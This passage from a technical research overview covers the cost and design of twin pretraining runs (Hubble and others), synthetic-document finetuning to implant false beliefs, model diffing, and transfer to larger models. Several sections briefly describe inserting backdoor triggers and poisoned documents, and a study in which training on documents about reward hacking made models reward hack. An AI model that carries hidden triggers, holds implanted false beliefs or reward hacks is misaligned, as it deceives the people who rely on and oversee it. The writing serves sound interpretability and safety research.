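For Hubble's smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the rule gives 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Wei and colleagues list the same number, but they probably used the same rule, so their running times are a better check. On A100 GPUs, the 1B model took 1,130 GPU-hours (35.5 hours on 32 GPUs) and the 8B model took 7,620 (119 hours on 64 GPUs), which is about 180 trillion operations per second per GPU in both cases. By the rule, the larger model should take 6.9 times as many GPU-hours as the smaller one, and it took 6.7 times as many. Timing a short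 run on one's own machines and scaling up by this rule should therefore give a usable budget.

### What Hubble and the 32-run study cost

The table gives GPU-hours for a single model. The figures for 500 billion tokens are simply five times the measured ones.

| Model | 100B tokens (measured) | 500B tokens (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,130 | 5,650 |
| 8B | 7,620 | 38,100 |

Hubble trained a standard and a perturbed version of each of these four, and these eight core models come to about 105,000 GPU-hours. The 8B pair trained on 500 billion tokens accounts for nearly three quarters of that. By the same arithmetic, the 13 additional models, which tested timing, interference, paraphrasing and depth, add only about 21,000.

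Wei and colleagues report using about 200,000 GPU-hours in all, about 74,000 more than the released models account for. They don't break down the total, but the difference probably includes trial runs, evaluation and earlier, slower versions of the setup. Anyone planning a similar project should plan for at least 50% more GPU-hours than the final runs need.

GPU rental prices change often and differ between providers. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a 1B pair trained on 100 billion tokens would cost about $4,500, an 8B pair trained on 500 billion tokens about $152,000, and the whole project $400,000. Wei and colleagues had a grant from a US program that gives researchers computing time, and support from NVIDIA.

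Speck and Shepard's 32 runs were much smaller. Each took 9.8 hours, so one machine would have needed 13 days to do them all in sequence. By the rule above, all 32 together needed about a twelfth of the operations of one Hubble 1B run.

This difference explains why experiments that retrain a model many times use small models. If each of the 2,550 runs in *LoRIF*'s leave-one-out test trained Hubble's 1B model on 100 billion tokens, the test would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, 14 times the budget of the entire Hubble project.

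### Storing the checkpoints

A weights-only checkpoint in bf16 takes 2 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint for resuming training also needs the optimizer state and usually a more precise copy of the weights, for a total of about 14 bytes per parameter. The estimates below assume a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, as in Hubble's timing runs.

| Run | Checkpoints | Weights only | Full training state |
|---|---|---|---|
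| 1B, 100B tokens | 24 | 0.06 TB | 0.4 TB |
| 8B, 100B tokens | 24 | 0.4 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 1B, 500B tokens | 119 | 0.3 TB | 2.0 TB |
| 8B, 500B tokens | 119 | 2.0 TB | 13.8 TB |

On these assumptions, the eight core models would fill about 38 TB. The tokenized text adds about 1 TB for each 500-billion-token corpus. Wei and colleagues had 80 TB of shared storage on their cluster, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face provided over 100 TB to distribute the models.

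Most of this space goes to optimizer states that nobody will use. Saving the weights at all 119 points and the full state at only ten would reduce the largest run's storage from 13.8 TB to about 3 TB. The full states worth keeping are those someone might later branch from, especially the one just before the first insertion. Speck and Shepard kept five checkpoints per run, and at 4 bytes per weight all 160 would fit in about 80 GB, so storage is hardly a concern for their models.

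### Ten experiments in one run

Hubble combines several kinds of inserted text in one perturbed model. Bordt and Pawelczyk went further in *Train Once, Answer All*, running ten unrelated experiments during a single training run. They argue that a language model already learns many tasks at once, so researchers should be able to intervene on several of them without the interventions interfering with each other.

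They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. The ten experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8 percent. That share is more than 20 times as large as in Hubble's shorter runs.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Repeats earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert answers to test questions, 4 to 144 copies | 106M | Yes | Accuracy rose by about 1 point at 4 copies and 19 points at 144 |
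| Add odd tokens to the ends of chats | 246M | Yes | Chats with rare tokens were the easiest to detect |
| Remove 1,000 passages the standard model could recite | 1.1B | Yes | The model still completed 74.4% of them |
| Insert two triggers for bad behavior | 235M | Yes | One made the model repeat its prompt, the other made it write gibberish |
| Replace nine whole batches | 19M | Yes | Loss on a batch fell sharply, then returned to the standard model's level |
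| Insert paraphrases of four invented texts | 26M | No | The model answered 25% of questions about them |
| Insert 500,000 synthetic math problems | 180M | No | It solved 51.5% of five-step problems, against 5.8% for the standard model |
| Add random noise to some tokens' embeddings | 210M | No | A statistical test could detect the noise afterward |
| Insert news articles from an unlearning benchmark | 152M | No | None reported |
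| Swap in ordinary unseen text | 1.5B | No | None reported |

Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact copy of the 1,000 passages, yet the model could still complete most of them. Many memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. For anyone building a pair, deleting exact copies of a text from the corpus therefore doesn't guarantee a standard model that never learned it.

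The experiment with invented texts adjusted the number of insertions during training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to correct answers to questions about the texts. It doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if that probability was too low and halved the number if it was too high, with limits on how fast the number could change. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. This is a practical way to make sure that a model learns something, but it makes the number of insertions depend on the model's progress. Assigning that number at random is better for measuring how the effect varies with the number of insertions.

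Bordt and Pawelczyk also had a standard model, but they had to train only the end of it themselves, because the Allen Institute for AI had already trained OLMo-2-1B and released its checkpoints. They gave their own model the same starting weights, the same batches apart from the changes, and the same learning rate for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps. Both models then needed a final stretch in which the learning rate falls to zero, so they trained the released checkpoint for another 10,000 steps on unaltered text.

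The perturbed run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and the extra stretch for the standard model should have taken about a tenth of that. Ten separate perturbed runs sharing the same standard model would have cost about nine times as much in total. (The H100 is a newer and faster chip than the A100, but this run also averaged only about 180 trillion operations per second per GPU. Estimates from one group's hardware can therefore be well off for another's.)

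The ten experiments barely affected the model's general performance. Its loss on unseen text was 2.6100 nats, compared with 2.6088 for the standard model, and its accuracy on 10,000 test questions held out of training was 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent.

### Checking whether the experiments interfere

All five repeated experiments agreed with the original findings, which is encouraging but limited evidence that combining them did no harm. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a different model and different data, so they tried to reproduce the original conclusions rather than exact numbers, such as the roughly 40 percent of removed passages that models completed in the original study. An interaction between experiments that made an effect a third larger or smaller could easily have gone unnoticed.

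They therefore devised a direct test that researchers can run before committing to a long training run. It starts from an existing checkpoint and trains it for 100 steps with about 1 percent of the text replaced by the data from one experiment. The researchers then measure the outcomes of all the experiments and repeat this for each one:

influence of experiment j on outcome i = outcome i after training on j's data − outcome i without any experiment's data

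The values with i = j show whether each experiment works, and the rest show whether it affects the other experiments. A final short run includes all the experiments at once.

They checked whether the test could find real interactions by inserting the answers to ten standard benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs also affected each other. They found no significant influences between the actual experiments, either with the 1B model or with the 7B and 13B OLMo models.

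The test's nine single-experiment runs and one combined run total 1,000 steps. Measuring how much the outcomes fluctuate in ordinary training took another 2,000 steps, so all of this should take about 3 percent of the main run's compute, not counting the evaluations.

Its main weakness is that 100 steps can't reveal interactions that build up over 100,000. The high concentration of inserted data partly compensates, because it should make fast interactions easier to see. The test can also miss small influences on a noisy score, because it counts an influence as real only if it exceeds the outcome's normal fluctuation. And it doesn't work for the experiment with removed passages, because withholding a text for 100 steps has no noticeable effect on a model that has already seen it many times.

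Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments that each change only a little of the data, and taking care when two of them target similar behavior. Hubble's ELLie items show how badly related texts can interfere with each other. Combining two sets of test questions on the same subject is therefore risky, but combining a set of test questions with a poisoning trigger should be fine.

### What a combined run can't separate

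In a combined run, researchers can't compare a model with one kind of inserted text to a model with none. They can still trace a specific result, such as recall of an invented text or a response to a trigger, to a specific experiment. But they can't tell which of the ten experiments caused a change in general ability, weights or activations. A method that compares two models would have to find the effects of all ten at once, and a swapped layer would carry over some of the effects of several experiments.

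A design with no standard model loses more information, because it leaves only the within-model gap between inserted and zero-copy texts, which hides spillover. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained perturbed models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, sizes for which the OLMo 2 family has no ready-made twins. For the math experiment, they had to compare the 546-million-parameter model with the standard 1B model. The smaller model did better, which is convincing evidence that it learned from the inserted problems, but the comparison can't measure how much it gained.

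### Branching from a shared checkpoint

If the inserted texts appear only late in training, the twins can share all earlier training and split at a checkpoint. The pronoun experiment on Pythia and the document swaps by Banaei and colleagues both worked this way.

Suppose a full run costs C and the twins differ only in the last fraction f of training. Then

cost of the pair = (1 − f)C + 2fC = (1 + f)C

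If someone else has already trained and released the shared part, only 2fC remains. The table applies this to Hubble-sized models trained on 100 billion tokens, with the last tenth rerun.

| Design | Full runs | 1B, GPU-hours | 8B, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs | 2 | 2,260 | 15,240 |
| Train the shared part, then two branches | 1.1 | 1,243 | 8,382 |
| Two branches from a released checkpoint | 0.2 | 226 | 1,524 |
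| One branch, with the released final model as its twin | 0.1 | 113 | 762 |

The cheapest option is to use the released final model as the twin without the inserted documents. This is risky because that model finished training on different hardware and possibly with different software. Retraining the standard branch removes that difference, and comparing the retrained branch with the released model also gives a noise floor.

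Bordt and Pawelczyk released *Pretrain Experiments*, software that continues training an OLMo-2 or OLMo-3 model from a checkpoint, inserts texts at chosen positions, and runs the evaluations from a single configuration file. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state. Pythia's checkpoints lack it, which is one reason to prefer a newer family of models.

A sudden change in the data can also disturb training. When Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 5 percent of the text in their short runs, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. At 0.001 percent they generally measured no effect, while 0.1 percent raised accuracy on the easiest math problems by 20 points. Short branches like these are good pilot studies. At the speed of their main run, 100 steps take about three GPU-hours, so a researcher can try a dozen doses in the GPU time that a full 1B run takes for the first few percent of its training.

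The effect of an insertion may peak some steps after the model trains on it. In the experiment with replaced batches, the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had trained on it, possibly because the optimizer carries part of each update into later steps. A checkpoint saved immediately after the insertion would show less than the full effect.

A branched pair is better than two full runs for some purposes, such as tests that switch off neurons or swap layers, which require the twins' neurons to match. A match is more likely in a branched pair because the twins are guaranteed to have identical weights until the first insertion and have less time to diverge afterward.

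A late branch doesn't allow a comparison between models that did and didn't see the texts early, so it can't show whether an early text changes how the model learns from later ones, or whether the model forgets it. A late branch is also a poor way to estimate what the same texts would do if spread over the whole run. In the study by Tice and colleagues, harmful examples had a much larger effect in an added final stage than when spread throughout training, though the late examples were also far more concentrated.

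The learning rate also differs. In Hubble's 100-billion-token runs, it has fallen to about an eighth of its peak when training is 90 percent complete. Updates then move the weights much less than earlier ones, although Hubble's timing runs show that models still strongly memorize texts repeated late in training.

Branching earlier recovers some of what is lost but takes more compute. In Hubble's timing study, for example, two of the six models have insertions from the start and need full runs. The other four could branch from the standard run just before their first insertion, which would reduce the total compute from six full runs to the equivalent of four and save about 2,260 GPU-hours.

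### Reusing released models

Suitable twins already exist for many questions. Testing a new membership inference method on Hubble requires only evaluation, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, and can use far less text. Scoring 100,000 texts of 100 tokens each with both 8B twins would take about half an A100 GPU-hour at the speed of Hubble's training. Training that pair on 500 billion tokens took an estimated 76,200 A100 GPU-hours.

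Researchers who reuse a suite can't choose which texts were inserted, how many times or when, and they have to train any missing control themselves. The prices of some controls that Hubble lacks show which ones an outside group might realistically supply.

| Missing control | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A second seed for the 1B pair, 100B tokens | 2 | 2,260 |
| A second seed for the 8B pair, 100B tokens | 2 | 15,240 |
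| An 8B model trained without only the texts to be unlearned, 500B tokens | 1 | 38,100 |

The second seed for the 1B pair is the best value for checking Hubble's smaller effects.

Partial reuse is often the best compromise. A group with its own texts can use Hubble's standard 1B model as one twin and train only the perturbed one, which takes 1,130 GPU-hours instead of 2,260. Within their own project, Wei and colleagues likewise used a single standard 1B model as the reference for the main perturbed model and for the timing, interference and paraphrase runs. An outside group would first have to show that it can reproduce the standard run. Training the first few thousand steps without insertions and comparing the result with a released checkpoint would reveal a mismatch before most of the money is spent.

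### Matching the design to the question

The cheapest adequate design depends on when the texts have to enter training and how many texts the claim covers. Testing a claim about one text requires repeated small runs, but a single pair of runs is often enough for a claim about thousands. The costs below are for a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens unless marked otherwise in the table. Costs for small models are based on Speck and Shepard's 9.8 hours per run.

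| Question | Cheapest adequate design | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a method detect texts that a model trained on? | Reuse Hubble's twins | A few GPU-hours |
| How many copies of a new text does a model need? | Short branches from a released checkpoint, then a longer one to confirm | Tens of GPU-hours, then 226 |
| Does the finished model remember texts it saw late? | Two branches from a released checkpoint, with zero-copy texts | 226 GPU-hours |
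| Do several unrelated kinds of text each have an effect? | One combined run, with a released standard model | 1,130 GPU-hours |
| Do texts seen early have a lasting effect? | Two full runs from the same starting weights | 2,260 GPU-hours |
| Can a diffing method find what was inserted from the start? | Full twins and a third model with neutral text in the same places | 3,390 GPU-hours |
| Does one early document affect the finished model? | Small models, eight seeds, one standard and two perturbed models per seed | 235 hours |
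| Which of many documents led to an output? | About 100 small models trained on random subsets | 980 hours |
| Does unlearning match a model that never saw the texts? | Reuse Hubble's 8B twins and train the missing reference model on 500B tokens | 38,100 GPU-hours |

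## Whether results carry over to other models

Researchers score methods on twin runs hoping the scores will predict how well the methods work on the models people use. Those models are far larger than the twins, go through more kinds of training, and learned most of their facts from documents that state them in many different ways.

The usual alternative to twin runs is to fine-tune facts or behaviors into a finished model, which is much cheaper and works on much larger models. But fine-tuning can leave traces that are much easier to find than those left by pretraining.

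### Teaching a finished model a false fact

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described a technique that later studies have adopted. A language model writes many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers then train a finished model on them as if they were more pretraining text. Wang and colleagues could insert all but the most implausible claims this way.

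A model that repeats a claim may only be parroting it, so in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models held such claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one of the least plausible was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

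They tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also challenged the claim, for example by telling the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly passed both kinds of test, except on the most absurd claims. The model that had been taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized the error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

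Stating the claim in the model's instructions worked well in tasks but usually failed under pressure, and editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that fine-tuned beliefs are robust. Its 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, kept their beliefs when challenged more reliably than a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed.

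Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check whether the models internally represented the false claims as true. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most of them as true. For a stricter test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false. These probes detected most of the inserted false claims and missed only the most plausible ones: all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

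The probes may have been detecting something about how the documents were written. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages did. Hubble's template biographies could mislead a probe in a similar way, but the zero-copy biographies use the same template and so serve as a control.

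### Why fine-tuned models are easy to read

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that a simple comparison can often reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned behaviors such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word.

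The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. It takes both models' activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text and averages the difference at each position. Minder and colleagues translated each average difference into tokens, and between 20 and 80 percent of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. When they added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text, the output came to resemble the fine-tuning documents.

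An auditor, GPT-5, used these results to try to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 meant the auditor had found the topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

| What the auditor had | Questions it could ask the models | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
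| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces probably appear because the data is narrow. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the fine-tuned model's activations, loss rose on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models they tested, fell on ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

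Mixing in ordinary text weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened them substantially, and with 40,000 pages no auditor averaged above a 2. Hubble's inserted texts are far more diluted, making up at most 0.08 percent of the training tokens. A diffing method that easily identifies a narrowly fine-tuned model might therefore find nothing in a twin pair.

Dilution may not be the only reason, because subtracting one twin's activations from the other's may be unreliable even without it. The number of other differences between two models may matter less, because Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, and the auditor did about as well.

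### The case for fine-tuning anyway

Slocum and colleagues worked with a model almost nine times the size of Hubble's largest. If their documents averaged 500 tokens, teaching it one claim took at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/1,500 of what a single run of Hubble's largest model took. Because each claim takes so little compute, a researcher can test dozens of them, with several seeds and a control model for each. The researcher can also compare each fine-tuned model with the original, which is exactly what it was before it learned the claim.

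Mixing web pages into the training data can also make fine-tuned models less artificial. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers of web pages and synthetic documents, the ratio at which Minder and colleagues' auditors failed, and Slocum's models still defended most of the claims. This suggests that a model can learn a fact well without an obvious trace. However, Minder and colleagues tested mixing only in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, learned the false facts less well with web pages mixed in.

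Even when the fine-tuning data is well mixed, the model learns the inserted text last, so fine-tuning has the same limits as a pair that branches late in training. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for twin runs when testing whether a method can read a fact that the model has clearly learned, but a poor one for tracing knowledge back to pretraining documents.

### How far Hubble is from the largest models

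Hubble's largest run took about 2.5 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated in September 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 20,000 times as many. The gap to the newest models is probably larger. Hubble's 8B model took about seven times as much compute as its 1B model, with both trained on 500 billion tokens. Reaching Grok 4's compute from the 8B model would take about five more sevenfold increases.

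Wei and colleagues point out that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their longest Hubble runs. If memorization depends on a text's share of the corpus, 256 copies in Hubble correspond to about 7,700 in Llama 3's corpus. But Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with the amount of clean data, so there may be no single rule for converting the number of insertions in a small run to the equivalent number in a large one.

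Even between Hubble's two model sizes, some results changed and others have been tested at only one size.

| Result | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| More copies make a text easier to detect | Yes | Yes |
| Training on paraphrased exam questions helps with the originals | No | No |
| After training on paraphrased biographies, the model can write out details from a name | No | Yes |
| Passages from popular books are easier to memorize | No | Slightly |
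| The model forgets texts inserted only in the first quarter of training | Yes | Not tested |
| Unlearning methods also damage its memory of similar texts | Not tested | Yes |

The paraphrase result shows that testing a method only on small models can be misleading. A method for finding facts that a model can recall from a person's name would have nothing to find in the 1B model. The forgetting result may not hold at 8B either, since Lesci, Meister and colleagues found that larger Pythia models took longer to forget what they had memorized.

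An odd effect can also be weaker in a larger model. When Hubble's models memorized a chat, they became less likely to predict the description of the character the speaker was playing. This happened at both sizes but was stronger at 1B.

Bordt and Pawelczyk made the same ten changes to the training data of models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The effects were often detectable in the smallest model and generally grew with size. The trigger that makes a model repeat its prompt worked even at 179 million parameters, and that model could answer some questions about the invented texts. But the inserted math problems taught a model to solve such problems only if it had at least 546 million parameters, so an effect that appears in larger models can be absent from a small run.

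### Whether the best method stays the best

When choosing a method, the ranking matters more than the scores. The best available check on whether rankings carry over between model sizes comes from the four membership inference methods that Wei and colleagues tested on both sizes of Hubble. When scores were averaged over all inserted texts, the methods ranked the same at 1B and 8B for book passages, biographies and exam questions. MinK%++ came first, Loss and MinK% were practically tied behind it, and Zlib came last.

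The ranking was less stable at particular numbers of copies. With 64 copies, MinK%++ beat Loss on every kind of text at 1B and lost to it on every kind at 8B.

| AUC at 64 copies | 1B, MinK%++ | 1B, Loss | 8B, MinK%++ | 8B, Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Biographies | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.887 | 0.748 | 0.994 | 1.0 |

Much of this reversal seems to come from how well the model memorized the texts. For book passages, the 8B model at 16 copies gives almost exactly the same results as the 1B model at 64, with AUCs of 0.813 for MinK%++ and 0.732 for Loss. Because the same number of copies can produce very different levels of memorization in two models, researchers comparing methods across model sizes should match the models by how well they memorized the texts, for instance by their loss on them.

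Matching would not remove every difference, since only the 8B model showed the drop in MinK%++ at 256 copies. Low copy counts probably matter more to someone auditing a large model. At four copies, MinK%++ was ahead on all three kinds of text at both model sizes.

Some rankings also carry over between separate studies. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier comparison of odd tokens added to training texts to make those texts detectable. Rare tokens again worked best, followed by tokens chosen by a model and then random ones.

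This evidence covers only simple methods that score a text's probability or look for a planted marker. Wei and colleagues ranked unlearning methods at only one model size, and nobody has published a ranking of attribution, localization or diffing methods across Hubble's model sizes. These methods depend more than the simple ones on how a network organizes its knowledge, so they could fail in more ways as models grow.

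### What later training does to inserted texts

Hubble's models are base models, meaning they have had no instruction training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant, and no reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Most models that people use have had both, and such training can reverse a result. In the alignment pretraining study by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, before assistant training the model trained on harmful examples behaved worse than the unfiltered model, but afterward it behaved better.

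Inserted documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. Models given the same alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values depending on which principles the documents discussed, and a method that examined only the fine-tuning data would miss the cause of the difference.

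Documents can influence a behavior without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that only discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, meaning to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Hubble's texts include nothing similar, because they were meant to test memory, not tendencies.

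Most fine-tuning studies also train in an unrealistic order. Slocum and colleagues inserted claims into a model that was already an assistant, but models normally learn most facts before they become assistants. Li and colleagues' design inserts the documents before assistant training, which is more realistic and costs much less than pretraining.

### How much weight a small-scale score deserves

The strongest argument for twin runs is that a small pair can show that a method's claim is wrong, whereas nobody has the correct answers for a frontier model. If a method finds an inserted fact in the twin trained without the inserted documents, it has a flaw that is unlikely to disappear in larger models. Missing a fact in the other twin is less conclusive, because a small model may not have learned the fact in a usable form.

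However, the texts on which methods do well in Hubble are the least realistic. Developers try to remove repeated text, and the web pages in Hubble's base corpus had been filtered this way before Wei and colleagues inserted up to 256 exact copies of a passage. A frontier model's knowledge of a well-known event comes from many pages that describe it differently, and a tendency such as flattering its users may have no identifiable source document. Hubble also includes thousands of texts with only one or four copies, which are closer to ordinary data, but the detection methods do only slightly better than guessing on them.

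Both arguments are sound. Twin runs are good for rejecting methods and finding out why they fail, but a high score on heavily repeated texts is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a frontier model, especially if the method is meant to explain a tendency.

### An experiment that could settle it

The open question is which substitute predicts better, a smaller model that learned the texts during pretraining or a model of the right size that learned them through fine-tuning. Hubble makes it possible to test this directly:

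1. Score a set of methods on the 8B twins. This gives the ranking to predict.
2. Score the same methods on the 1B twins.
3. Fine-tune the inserted texts into the standard 8B model, once alone and once mixed with web pages, until its loss on them matches the perturbed model's. Score the methods again, using the standard model as the reference.
4. See whether the ranking from step 2 or step 3 is closer to the one from step 1.

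If the 1B twins predict the ranking better than the fine-tuned models do, how a model learned a text matters more than the model's size, and small twin runs are worth their cost. If the fine-tuned models predict it better, most method testing could move to fine-tuning and use much larger models. The answer could differ by type of method. For example, membership inference results might carry over well from the 1B twins, while diffing results don't carry over from either set of models.

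The fine-tuning takes little compute. One pass over all the inserted copies would take about six GPU-hours for the 8B model. Getting enough methods to compare is harder. With ten methods, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and showing that one substitute predicts better than the other would take more methods.

Repeating the scoring after giving all the models the same instruction training would show whether the ranking holds. Testing the trend with model size would require a third, larger pair. Training two 30-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each would take almost four times the compute of the 8B pair, and each run would still use less than 1/5,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4.
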